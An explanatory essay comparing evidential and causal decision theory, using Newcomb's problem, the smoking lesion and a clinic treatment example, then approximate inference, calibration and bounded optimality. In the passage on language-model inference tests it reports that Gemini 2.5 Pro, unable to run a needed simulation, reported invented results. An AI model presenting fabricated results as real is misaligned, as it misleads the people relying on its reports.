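# Choosing an agent's decision rule by how it fails under approximate inference

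## Decision rules, exact updating and approximate inference

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The agent can be a person, an organisation or a computer program. The theory expresses the agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as numbers called utilities. A decision rule is a procedure that takes those beliefs and preferences and returns an act. Under all the best-known rules, the agent maximises expected utility. For each act, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products, then it chooses the act with the largest total.

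Those probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying raises it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case, in which the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without. If the student studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If not, the week is more enjoyable, and the utilities are 5 and −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

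Studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it, so nothing turns here on which of the two relations the probabilities track. In other cases a great deal does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by the news that the agent performs it:

EU(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e)

Here a is an act, e an outcome, u(e) the utility of that outcome, and P(e | a) the ordinary conditional probability, that is, how likely e is among the cases in which the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the sum and changes the probability:

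EU(a) = Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e)

The do(a) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(e | do(a)) is the probability of e if an outside intervention set the act to a and removed the influence of the act's usual causes. CDT has several other formulations, but they lead to the same choices in the cases below.

Both formulas assume that the agent's probabilities reflect what it has learned. The standard account of learning is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose half the patients in a clinic are severely ill and a certain fever is four times as common among them as among the mild cases. A doctor who sees the fever should raise their confidence that the patient is severely ill from 50% to 80%.

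### Where the two rules part

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, made philosophers notice the difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, an EDT agent values taking one box at 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000 and taking both at 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did.

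The disagreement arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) calculated that an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.05%. They suggest that weaker versions of the problem are fairly common, for instance when an employer guesses whether an employee is trustworthy. Philosophers have argued over the right answer for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up rich. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would tell the agent to take both, whatever the friend saw.

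In the smoking lesion problem, most people's intuitions favor CDT instead. Smoking does not cause cancer in this problem, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and the chance of cancer is 80% among smokers and 20% among non-smokers. An EDT agent values smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it abstains. If half of all people get cancer, a CDT agent values smoking at −4 and abstaining at −5, so it smokes. Most people find abstaining odd because it gives up a pleasure without preventing anything. Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker would feel the urge that the lesion produces, and that once she has taken this "tickle" into account, her smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion.

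### A treatment example

The structure shared by Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can also arise in a clinic, without a mind-reader or false medical claims. In this made-up example, half the patients are severely ill. The doctor has no test for severity, yet her choices correlate with it because something in how a patient looks or breathes sways her. She can neither name this cue nor enter it in her calculations. She treats 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

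| | Share of patients | Share the doctor treats | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Treatment helps everyone. It adds 20 percentage points to the recovery rate of the severe and 10 to that of the mild.

Suppose the doctor now decides by EDT, with recovery worth 1 and anything else worth 0. Treatment is four times as common among severely ill patients as among mildly ill ones, so learning that she is about to treat is evidence of severe illness, just as the fever was. It raises her confidence that the patient is severely ill from 50% to 80%. Learning that she is about to withhold treatment lowers it from 50% to 20%.

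- Treat: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%
- Withhold: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%

She withholds treatment. Under CDT she leaves her estimate of severity at 50% for both acts.

- Treat: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- Withhold: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

She treats. (That 70% turns up in both comparisons is an accident of the numbers.)

The EDT figures are accurate. Of the patients the doctor has treated, 58% recovered, and of those she left untreated, 70% did. Treatment looks harmful because she treated mostly severe cases, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. But if she relied on this comparison and stopped treating anyone, 55% of patients would recover, compared with 70% if she treated everyone. Her regret, the difference between her result and that of the best available choice, would be 15 percentage points.

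The two rules agree if a test tells her how severe the illness is. For a severe patient both compare 50% with 30%, and for a mild one both compare 90% with 80%, so she treats under either rule. Once she knows the severity, her inclination to treat gives her no further information about it. Decision theorists say that the severity screens off the act from the state of the patient.

### What it means to be unable to update on something

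Everitt and colleagues supply a formal version of this set-up. Their environment contains a hidden state s, the agent's act a and an outcome e, with a joint probability that splits into three factors:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The hidden state comes first. It influences the act, and state and act together produce the outcome. By definition it holds information that is "inaccessible to the agent at the time of the decision". In the clinic s is severity, and the middle factor is the doctor's habit of treating 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Written out over the hidden states, the two rules use these probabilities:

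EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The two rules differ only in the last factor. An EDT agent lets the act it is considering change its estimate of the hidden state, and a CDT agent does not. The rules therefore agree whenever P(s | a) equals P(s). This holds when the probability of each act is the same in every hidden state. It holds trivially when only one hidden state is possible, as it is for an agent that has already learned s.

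*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) includes the agent's observations in both formulas, so each rule uses probabilities conditional on the act (or the intervention) and everything the agent has seen. The paper's example is a Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Because the agent can see whether the million is there, its choice gives it no further information about the prediction, and it takes both boxes under either rule.

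An agent can know about a factor and still be unable to update on it. The doctor may know that half her patients have the severe form and that severity influences her decision, but she cannot find out which form a patient has before she acts, so she cannot condition on it. A hidden input is a factor that influences the decision but that the agent cannot condition on in time.

The CDT calculation requires more knowledge than the EDT one. A doctor whose records show only whether each patient was treated and whether they recovered can read off the EDT figures, 58% and 70%, but not the CDT figures, 70% and 55%. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one can get the CDT figures from a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the act and records what follows. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the same decision.

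CDT's choices also depend on how the modeller represents uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues show that moving uncertainty out of the hidden state and treating it as chance can change what CDT chooses, though it changes neither EDT's choices nor any observable probability of acts and outcomes. If the clinic is modelled as having only one kind of patient, who recovers 58% of the time with treatment and 70% without, a CDT doctor withholds treatment, as an EDT doctor does. So if CDT repairs the errors that EDT makes over hidden inputs, as the researcher Abram Demski has claimed, it does so only where the agent's model represents the hidden input as a common cause of act and outcome. Everitt and colleagues regard the general question of what belongs in the hidden state as open.

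### Why exact updating is often out of reach

The clinic has one hidden factor with two values, so the calculation is easy. But thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a billion possible combinations. The usual way to keep such a problem manageable is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the ones that directly influence it and gives each variable a small table of probabilities. Even when the tables are small, drawing conclusions from them may take a lot of computation.

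*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises the main results. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A network can encode any puzzle of the form "can these switches be set so that all these conditions hold?", so a method that was fast for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an approximate answer within a set margin of error is also NP-hard. Random sampling can't quickly provide that guarantee for every network either, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

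These results concern the worst case, so a particular agent in a particular environment may still be able to update exactly, or nearly so. Exact inference is fast when the network has low treewidth, meaning that its shape is close to a tree. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, trace that insight to 1988 work by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter, and give reasons to think that the memory an exact method needs grows exponentially as networks depart from that shape. Dagum and Luby later found a fast sampling method for networks without extreme probabilities, which Huggins takes as a hint that near-certainty, more than chance, makes inference hard.

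Computing a posterior requires dividing prior times likelihood by a total taken over every possibility. *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2021) notes that this total rarely has a formula outside stylised problems. Some simulation methods avoid computing it and, with enough draws, come as close to the true posterior as one likes, though halving the error takes four times as many draws. These methods fail or take too long when the likelihood itself has no formula, or when there are too many unknowns or too much data. Statisticians then substitute something easier to compute and accept that it will stay somewhat inaccurate. Approximate inference here means using any such substitute for the exact posterior.

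*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests how closely language models can approximate an exact posterior. The prompt described a fictional laboratory with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave all the relevant probabilities. Models answering without a reasoning step ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version with no closed-form answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no means of running one, and reported invented results. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

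That result is encouraging about calculation but weaker evidence about agents in general, because the prompt had already listed every variable that mattered. Conditions outside such a test are harder. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models in multi-step games update in a roughly Bayesian way at first, then drift away from Bayesian updating as the interaction goes on.

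### Four ways of falling short

An agent can fall short of exact updating for four reasons, and the remedy for one often doesn't help with another. The clinic example can illustrate all four.

The doctor's problem so far has been a missing input, because severity influences her choice but she cannot condition on it. Data from more patients would only make the 58% and 70% figures more precise, and a faster computer would only produce them sooner. She needs either to know the severity or to use a rule that does not go wrong without it.

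Suppose instead that she has thirty signs of severity to consider, a correct model linking them to the illness, and five minutes. She lacks only the time to compute the exact posterior, so she approximates it. The exact probability that the patient is severely ill might be 40%, while her shortcut gives 60%. With the numbers above, this error is harmless because treatment is better for both groups. It matters if treatment also has side effects as bad as a 15-point loss in the chance of recovery. Treatment is then worthwhile only for patients more than 50% likely to be severely ill, so the shortcut leads her to treat a patient she shouldn't. The harm done by an approximate posterior depends on both the size of the error and how close the decision was.

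The doctor also has to estimate the recovery rates in the table. If she estimates the rates for mild patients from ten people she treated and ten she did not, the estimated benefit of treatment has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, while the true benefit is only 10. She could easily conclude that treatment harms mild patients. A thousand patients in each group would cut the standard error to 1.6 points.

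A wrong model is harder to correct. Suppose three colleagues each tell the doctor about the patient's fever, and she treats their reports as independent although all three read it off the same chart. One report should bring her to 80%. Under her assumption, three bring her to odds of 64 to 1, or over 98%. Her arithmetic is exact and she has all the inputs, but her model of how the reports arise is false. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in software that directs several language models and tools, where repeated calls can return correlated evidence. They recommend deliberately cautious updating and handing the decision to a human when confidence is fragile.

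Machine learning has a similar list. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) separates the errors that come from restricting the kinds of model considered, having finite data, and stopping the computation early. These correspond loosely to a wrong model, noisy estimates and an approximate posterior. The list has no separate entry for an omitted input, because it takes the learner's inputs as given. Reducing one error can also increase another. As *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out, a learner with a fixed time budget may have to use less data or a simpler model to make its computation more exact.

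Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare EDT and CDT in pure form. In their one-shot setting, the two rules would agree for an agent that already knew the hidden state. Doctors, investors and computer programs rarely know that much. They leave things out, compute approximately, learn from small samples and hold some false beliefs. Rules that agree for a perfect reasoner can then lead them to different acts, with very different losses. Which rule should such an agent follow, and how much should it count in a rule's favour that it would be right for an agent without these limits?

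## Settling what a decision rule is to be judged by

The doctor who withholds treatment under EDT lowers her patients' recovery rate by 15 percentage points. If she had a test for severity, she would treat them all under the same rule. Ideal-case correctness requires a rule to give the right choice when beliefs are coherent, complete and exactly updated. EDT meets that standard in the clinic, so someone who judges rules by it will blame the doctor's information. Someone who judges rules by how they behave under limits will blame EDT, because this doctor has no test and the rule led her to the wrong choice.

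### The partly rational agent

David Lewis, who published one of the main versions of CDT in 1981, came to this question through the tickle defence. Defenders of EDT had argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her act could give her, so EDT and CDT agree. Lewis accepted this for a fully rational agent, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge, so a Newcomb problem can't arise for her. But he thought decision theory should also cover the partly rational agent and let us judge whether her imperfect way of deciding will lead her to choose correctly. Such an agent may face a moderate Newcomb problem because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or because she can't quite tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts. The doctor is a clear example, since she is swayed by a cue she can't name.

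Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the same complaint applies to CDT. A CDT agent needs probabilities for rival hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on her acts, and she may also be unable to work these out. The clinic example supports his reply, because a doctor without trial data will withhold treatment under CDT as well if she mistakes the raw recovery rates for effects of treatment.

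So both rules require more than a limited agent may have. But agents may not fall short of the two requirements equally often, and the shortfalls may not do equal harm. One doctor might know from a published trial that treatment helps but have no idea what about a patient's breathing sways her decision, while another might know exactly what sways her but have no trial to consult. Huttegger's reply leaves open Lewis's question about what happens when such people follow each rule.

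Huttegger thinks that we should compare theories in their best versions, and that whether a given agent can use a theory is an important but separate question. There are good reasons for this view. If any agent's failure with a rule counted against the rule, every rule would be refuted, because some people can't multiply. Agents' limits also change. A finding that EDT does badly for doctors without a severity test stops applying once they have the test, while a finding about exact updating with full information still holds. Huttegger says that he is not trying to design theories for bounded agents, and he intentionally idealises deliberation, modelling an agent who keeps examining her own attitudes until she learns nothing new from her act.

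For Huttegger, an agent acts with integrity if her choice rests purely on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as correct. An agent like the doctor, who believes that hidden factors also influence her choice, isn't irrational, but she is "of two minds" and partly looks at her own choice as an outside observer would. Huttegger holds that EDT and CDT conflict only for such agents. He and Lewis are therefore close on the facts, but they disagree about whether an agent without integrity is a test of a decision theory or has a problem that doesn't come from the theory.

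### What makes an act right and how to choose one

Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate a criterion of right choice, which states what makes an act the right one, from a procedure for choosing, which is the series of steps an agent goes through. The two can differ without contradiction. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness before they act, because the calculation is slow and others distrust people who make it.

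By CDT's own standard, an agent should sometimes follow a different procedure too. Suppose she knows that in a week she will face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 95% of the time, and someone offers her a pill that will make her take one box. Taking the pill now would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and raise her expected winnings from $51,000 to $950,000, so by CDT's standard she should take it. If she refuses and the predictor then fills the boxes, by the same standard she should take both. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when, by its own standard, an agent should follow some other procedure. Many of them consider this a weak objection to CDT, as they do for utilitarianism. They care more about the principle that it is never rational to choose something that will definitely make things worse, which one-boxing violates once the contents are fixed. No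 criterion can satisfy that principle and also avoid being self-effacing.

One can agree with Huttegger about criteria and with Lewis about procedures, and someone choosing a rule for a limited agent is choosing a procedure. But one still has to decide whether a criterion applies to the evidence the agent has or to the evidence she would ideally have. Applied to the doctor's actual evidence, EDT makes withholding the right act, so Lewis's complaint applies to the criterion too. Abram Demski rejects this compromise for another reason. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that in a prisoner's dilemma defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. But Demski thinks that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set some of them against the others.

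Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision theories as heuristics*, suspects that much of the argument over EDT and CDT has been about procedures. He regards the standard verdicts on Newcomb's problem, two boxes for CDT and one for EDT, as quick applications of each rule to the most striking features of the case. A more careful CDT agent who doesn't fully understand how the predictor works would leave some probability on a causal link she has missed. At the usual stakes, she should take one box if that probability exceeds one in a thousand, since she gives up a sure $1,000 for that chance of gaining $1,000,000. He adds that a careful EDT agent might take both boxes after weighing all her evidence against backward causation. This is less convincing, because EDT needs only a correlation between choice and prediction, which an ordinary common cause can supply.

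If the two rules are heuristics, we can fairly ask which needs a more detailed description of a situation, or which takes more computing. Several people who replied to the essay wanted to postpone this comparison. They argued that until researchers have found the ideal, nobody knows what a heuristic approximates or how well. One of them thought EDT was too loosely specified to assess at all, because different ways of completing it turn it into CDT or into quite different theories. Cotton-Barratt answered that one can compare heuristics by how they perform, given a model of the world and of what is valuable, though he allowed that the ideal might be the better thing to study. The clinic example gives his answer some limited support, because we can tell without solving Newcomb's problem that treating everyone is better than treating no one, since more patients recover.

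### Testing acts and testing rules

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) treats decision theory as an experimental subject, using thought experiments with the same parts as a drug trial: something to vary, an outcome to measure, and controls for everything else. On Greene's account, one-boxers and two-boxers are running different experiments on Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. One-boxers vary the decision theory that the agent follows and let an accurate predictor respond to it, so agents whose theory favours one box tend to get $1,000,000 and the others tend to get $1,000.

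Greene prefers to vary the theory while holding people's goals, abilities, beliefs and luck fixed. He argues that those who tend to do best should then be the most rational, and that it is odd to count rationality as one more handicap. This doesn't support EDT, whose followers take both boxes when the contents are visible and tend to end up as poor as CDT's followers. A success-first theory, in Greene's sense, makes its followers do well in the visible version too. Defenders of CDT can reject this standard, hold that rationality concerns the effects of acts, and accept that rational people will sometimes end up poorer than others. Greene grants that this position is consistent and only asks them not to say that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards a predicted choice of one box.

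In the smoking lesion, by contrast, neither the agent's decision nor the theory she follows affects whether she has the lesion. Whichever of the two we vary, abstaining deprives her of the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. Greene concludes that she should smoke, and says this argument is a better reason for that conclusion than the intuition that smoking is fine.

Greene's account has a place for both standards. In idealised decision theory, the experimenter stipulates that the agent can compute without limit and that her probabilities match the objective chances. Greene writes that demanding good results despite false beliefs would be like demanding that a flu treatment cure people who mistakenly believe they have flu. In non-idealised decision theory, the experimenter specifies a set of decision problems, the agent's limited cognitive abilities and the time she has, then tries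 different theories and compares their weighted average success.

Only theories can differ in this second kind of experiment, because an act has the same results whatever process selected it. The best act for a hurried agent is therefore also the best act for an ideal one. In the clinic, treating is better for every patient, whoever makes the choice. The doctor's limits matter because they affect which rule will get her to treat. Ranking EDT and CDT under limits also requires weighting problems by how likely the agent is to meet them, because EDT beats CDT by about $899,000 a round against a good predictor but does worse in the clinic.

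Greene excludes problems in which the rewards depend essentially on which theory the agent uses. Otherwise, one could discredit any rule by imagining a demon that fines agents for following it.

### Whether the agent fits the problem

In 2026 Demski defined a decision problem in a way that makes such experiments more exact, and used the definition to answer Lewis. He starts from different views of what decision theory is for. On the advice stance, the theorist advises someone who already faces a choice. All that matters is what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of the agent's subjective state (her probabilities, utilities and perhaps causal beliefs) and the acts open to her. On the design stance, the theorist is building the agent. A decision procedure is then a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem is a function from procedures to worlds, possibly involving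 chance. The problem applies the procedure at one or more decision-points and outputs a history of what happened, including the utility. The history can depend on what the procedure would choose in various situations, as it does in Newcomb's problem, but not on the procedure's source code.

This definition lets us check whether a procedure fits the problem as described. In the smoking lesion with the earlier numbers, half of all people get cancer, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. If everyone in the problem follows CDT, everyone smokes and half still get cancer, so the rate among smokers is 50%. A CDT agent who knows that she and the others follow CDT therefore can't believe the 80% figure. If the others don't follow CDT, she can believe it of them but has no reason to apply it to herself. Demski concludes that the problem is miscalibrated for CDT, because the probabilities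 given to the agent don't match those that result from putting her in it. Lewis's framework can't be used to detect this mismatch, because a decision-point with false statistics is still coherent.

Demski offers two ways to make calibration precise. Observation calibration ties each consultation of the procedure to something the agent observes, and requires her probabilities to equal the true probabilities given that observation. It sets no condition on observations that never occur. Subjective-state calibration is stricter, requiring the agent's beliefs in a given state of mind to match what is true across all consultations in that state, including those that a predictor only imagines.

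Observation calibration allows Newcomb's problem with visible contents, but subjective-state calibration does not. In this problem, the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. EDT and CDT agents would take both, so they never see a full large box, yet the predictor has to consider what they would do if they saw one. Observation calibration allows this because the observation has probability zero. Subjective-state calibration rules it out because the imagined agent is certain that the box is full when it is empty. A repaired version has the agent believe only that the box appears full and assign an accurate probability to its being full.

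The choice between the two conditions affects which rules look good. Observation calibration favours updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent picks the policy that would have been best before she observed anything and then sticks to it. Demski shows that UDT is optimal for any observation-calibrated problem, but only if it is given the right prior for that problem. EDT and CDT need no such prior, since EDT uses only the decision-point and CDT uses the decision-point plus causal information. Subjective-state calibration favours rules that update on what the agent sees, but it builds in a view about how an agent should reason when she might be one of several copies. Demski prefers observation calibration because it covers more cases, but allows that the two may be equally expressive.

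Calibration is a particular problem for EDT because a calibrated agent gives probability zero to any act she will certainly not choose, which leaves the expected utility conditional on that act undefined. Demski prefers either to assume that every act has some small chance of happening by accident, or to exempt the agent's probabilities for her own acts from the calibration requirement. He warns against forbidding the agent to choose acts she considers impossible, since a badly chosen prior could then force her into any act.

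The clinic, as first described, is not calibrated for either rule, because the doctor treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones only in the past. If she now follows EDT and withholds treatment from everyone, half of her untreated patients are severe, where before most were mild, and 55% recover instead of the 70% she expected. When she notices, she will compare that 55% with the old 58% for treated patients and start treating. Then 70% recover, and she has no reason to go back. Under CDT she treats everyone from the start and gets the 70% she expected. Her beliefs about her own habits are just as out of date, but CDT doesn't use them.

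Demski reads Lewis as an advice-giver, who can imagine advising a slightly irrational person, and replies that designers don't introduce flaws on purpose. He also thinks it unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then blame her rule for the outcome. In his view, if a procedure can't fit a problem, that usually counts in its favour, because its users will never make the supposed mistake. He adds that we can compare two procedures only on problems calibrated for both. He also thinks that an agent with no introspective access to her beliefs or decision procedure can still learn how she behaves by watching herself, and that this is enough for the tickle defence.

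This is a strong reply to the textbook smoking lesion. It is weaker against the partly rational agent in general, because designers inherit flaws they never chose to introduce, such as a missing sensor or a shortage of time. Calibrated beliefs can also omit a lot. Suppose the old cue still determines the doctor's choice for one patient in ten, and she treats all the rest. Of her untreated patients, 80% are mild cases and 70% recover. Of those she treats, 69.4% recover. Her figures about her own behaviour are exactly right, but the hidden input still affects her choices and EDT still favours withholding, though the apparent advantage has fallen from 12 percentage points to 0.6. If she followed that advice with most patients, the comparison would shift back towards treatment.

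Approximate inference is harder to accommodate. A doctor whose shortcut overstates the chance of severe illness is not calibrated, so by Demski's reasoning we shouldn't hold the result against her decision rule. This is fair to the rule, but it doesn't much help someone who has to choose a rule for her. Demski concedes that calibration is often unrealistic, since agents can be deeply mistaken and Bayesian updating doesn't always correct them. He would drop the calibration requirement only if guarantees about what an agent can learn replaced it.

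### Reasons and verdicts

All these ways of testing a rule assume that someone can recognise a good result. In decision theory, the evidence that a result is good is often a strong feeling about a case. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed has Billy offer Suzie a choice between Bet 1 and Bet 2, both on the proposition that the past was such as to make her take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays her $10 if the proposition is true and costs her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays her $1 if it is true and costs her $10 if it is false. Her choice can't affect the past, and Bet 1 comes out $9 better either way, so under CDT she takes Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the proposition is certain to be false and she is certain to lose $1, whereas she would have been certain to win $1 with Bet 2. Ahmed considers this plainly bad advice and CDT therefore refuted.

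In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects to the habit of starting from a verdict about what to choose and then fitting a theory to it. He compares this to a gambler who feels sure that he should play an unfamiliar dice game and infers that the winning outcomes must be likely. He argues that to say one should choose an act is to say one has decisive reasons for it, so any justification has to come from those reasons, and the feeling that the verdict is right adds nothing. One of his targets is an earlier argument by Demski, who claims that CDT gives the correct answer in a modified smoking lesion problem and updateless EDT does not.

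In the original smoking lesion problem, DiGiovanni shares the common view that one should smoke. The likely reason is that one shouldn't choose an act just because it would be good news. But he also feels that he should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of himself, and the obvious reason, that the copy will do whatever he does, looks a lot like choosing an act because it would be good news. He thinks one should then examine these reasons rather than rely on verdicts about cases. Perhaps news does matter after all, or perhaps a person is in some sense identical with her decision algorithm and so controls both choices. But he thinks one shouldn't adopt that view of persons on the grounds that it yields cooperation.

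An obvious objection is that reasons need justifying too. DiGiovanni answers that some are compelling in themselves, and that even if all reasons have to support one another, verdicts can't add to that support, because they are only judgments about where the balance of reasons lies. A better objection is that a firm verdict may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts this possibility but points out that people get very little feedback on such hunches in decision theory, and says he would change his mind if someone showed that the hunches had a good track record.

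Where feedback is plentiful, DiGiovanni's argument has less force against judging by results. A hospital can count recoveries without consulting anyone's intuition about what the doctor should have done. Greene's case for smoking rests on what abstaining would and wouldn't prevent, not on a starting verdict. Even Ahmed's argument can be restated as the claim that one should prefer a certain gain to a certain loss. A defender of CDT will answer that the certainty arises because the act is a sign of the past, and the two are then arguing about reasons, as DiGiovanni wants. He also worries about what "performing well" means under uncertainty, and he doubts that a bad pattern across many choices shows what is wrong with any one of them. But he doesn't object to an agent binding herself to a policy when her present beliefs and values favour it, so he too can accept a procedure that differs from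 the theory behind it.

The doctor can use both kinds of argument. She might find from a year's records that patients do better when she treats everyone, and that may be all she needs to choose a procedure for her own clinic. The procedure works because treatment helps severe and mild patients alike. If she moves to a hospital where the same drug harms mild patients, the old records will still support treating everyone, and she will know what to check only if she knows why the procedure worked.

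## Counting the cost of computation: bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis

Greene's comparison of rules for limited agents fixes in advance how much time the agent has. A doctor given an hour therefore scores no lower for using all of it than for using a minute, even if other patients are waiting. Another line of research includes a penalty for thinking in the score.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that a rational decision method has to suit both the environment and the decision-maker's mental limits. He proposed satisficing, in which an agent looks at options in turn and takes the first that is good enough. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "type II", which maximises it after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses.

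Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that Good's idea is difficult to apply to one decision at a time, because working out the best way to think about a decision also takes time and is often harder than making the decision. They proposed optimising the agent's program instead, since the program is what a designer can choose.

### The best program for a machine

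Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a class of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in an environment from that class. A bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, has to be the best of all conceivable agents, including ones that no program could imitate in time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one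 it is, but it exists, so some program can always meet the standard of bounded optimality.

This standard covers missing inputs as well as slow calculation, because the description of an environment includes what the agent can observe there. For the doctor, who can't observe severity, the best program is a single instruction to treat everyone, which uses neither EDT nor CDT. If the class of environments also includes hospitals where the drug harms mild patients, a better program might check which hospital it is in, and estimating the effects of treatment might then be worthwhile. But which program is best can depend on how common each kind of hospital is, and somebody has to specify that.

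Computational limits can change which strategy is best, not just how well an agent carries it out. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither gains by departing alone) is to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple machines with few enough internal states.

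Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine, using a mail sorter as their example. The sorter has to read each address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives, or the mail jams. Its program can call on several procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, the expected reward of acting at once on its recommendation. With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second reduces the reward by c, it runs the procedure with the largest q − ct.

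An unknown deadline is more complicated, because it can help to have a rough answer ready. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. One procedure takes two seconds and has quality 0.2, and another takes five and has quality 0.5. Running only the slower one gives an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the machine runs the quick one first, it has a rough answer after two seconds but doesn't get the better one until seven seconds have passed. The expected quality is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. If the quick procedure were slightly better, running both would be the better choice.

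### Subtracting the cost of thought

Psychologists have adapted this idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person in a given situation as

h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ), over all heuristics h that the person's brain can carry out

The result is the judgment, decision or change of belief the heuristic produces. The cost is what else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. This is Russell and Subramanian's q − ct with a broader notion of cost. Lieder and Griffiths derive it from bounded optimality by dividing a lifetime into separate episodes, so that time spent on one decision counts as time lost to others.

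They think evolution, development and learning have usually found a good heuristic already, so people don't have to solve this equation in their heads. A researcher describes the problem that a mental process has to solve, lists the available operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

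A heuristic that is best for one set of limits can be bad for another. Lieder and Griffiths note that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. They suggest averaging over the environments that fit what is known, and plan to handle uncertainty about people's abilities the same way. This matters when a designer chooses a rule for an agent, because the designer may misjudge the agent's limits.

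*Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) describes versions that penalize agents for using information rather than time, for instance according to how far their behaviour departs from a default policy. An agent under such a penalty chooses partly at random, because always picking the best act would raise the penalty by more than it raised the reward.

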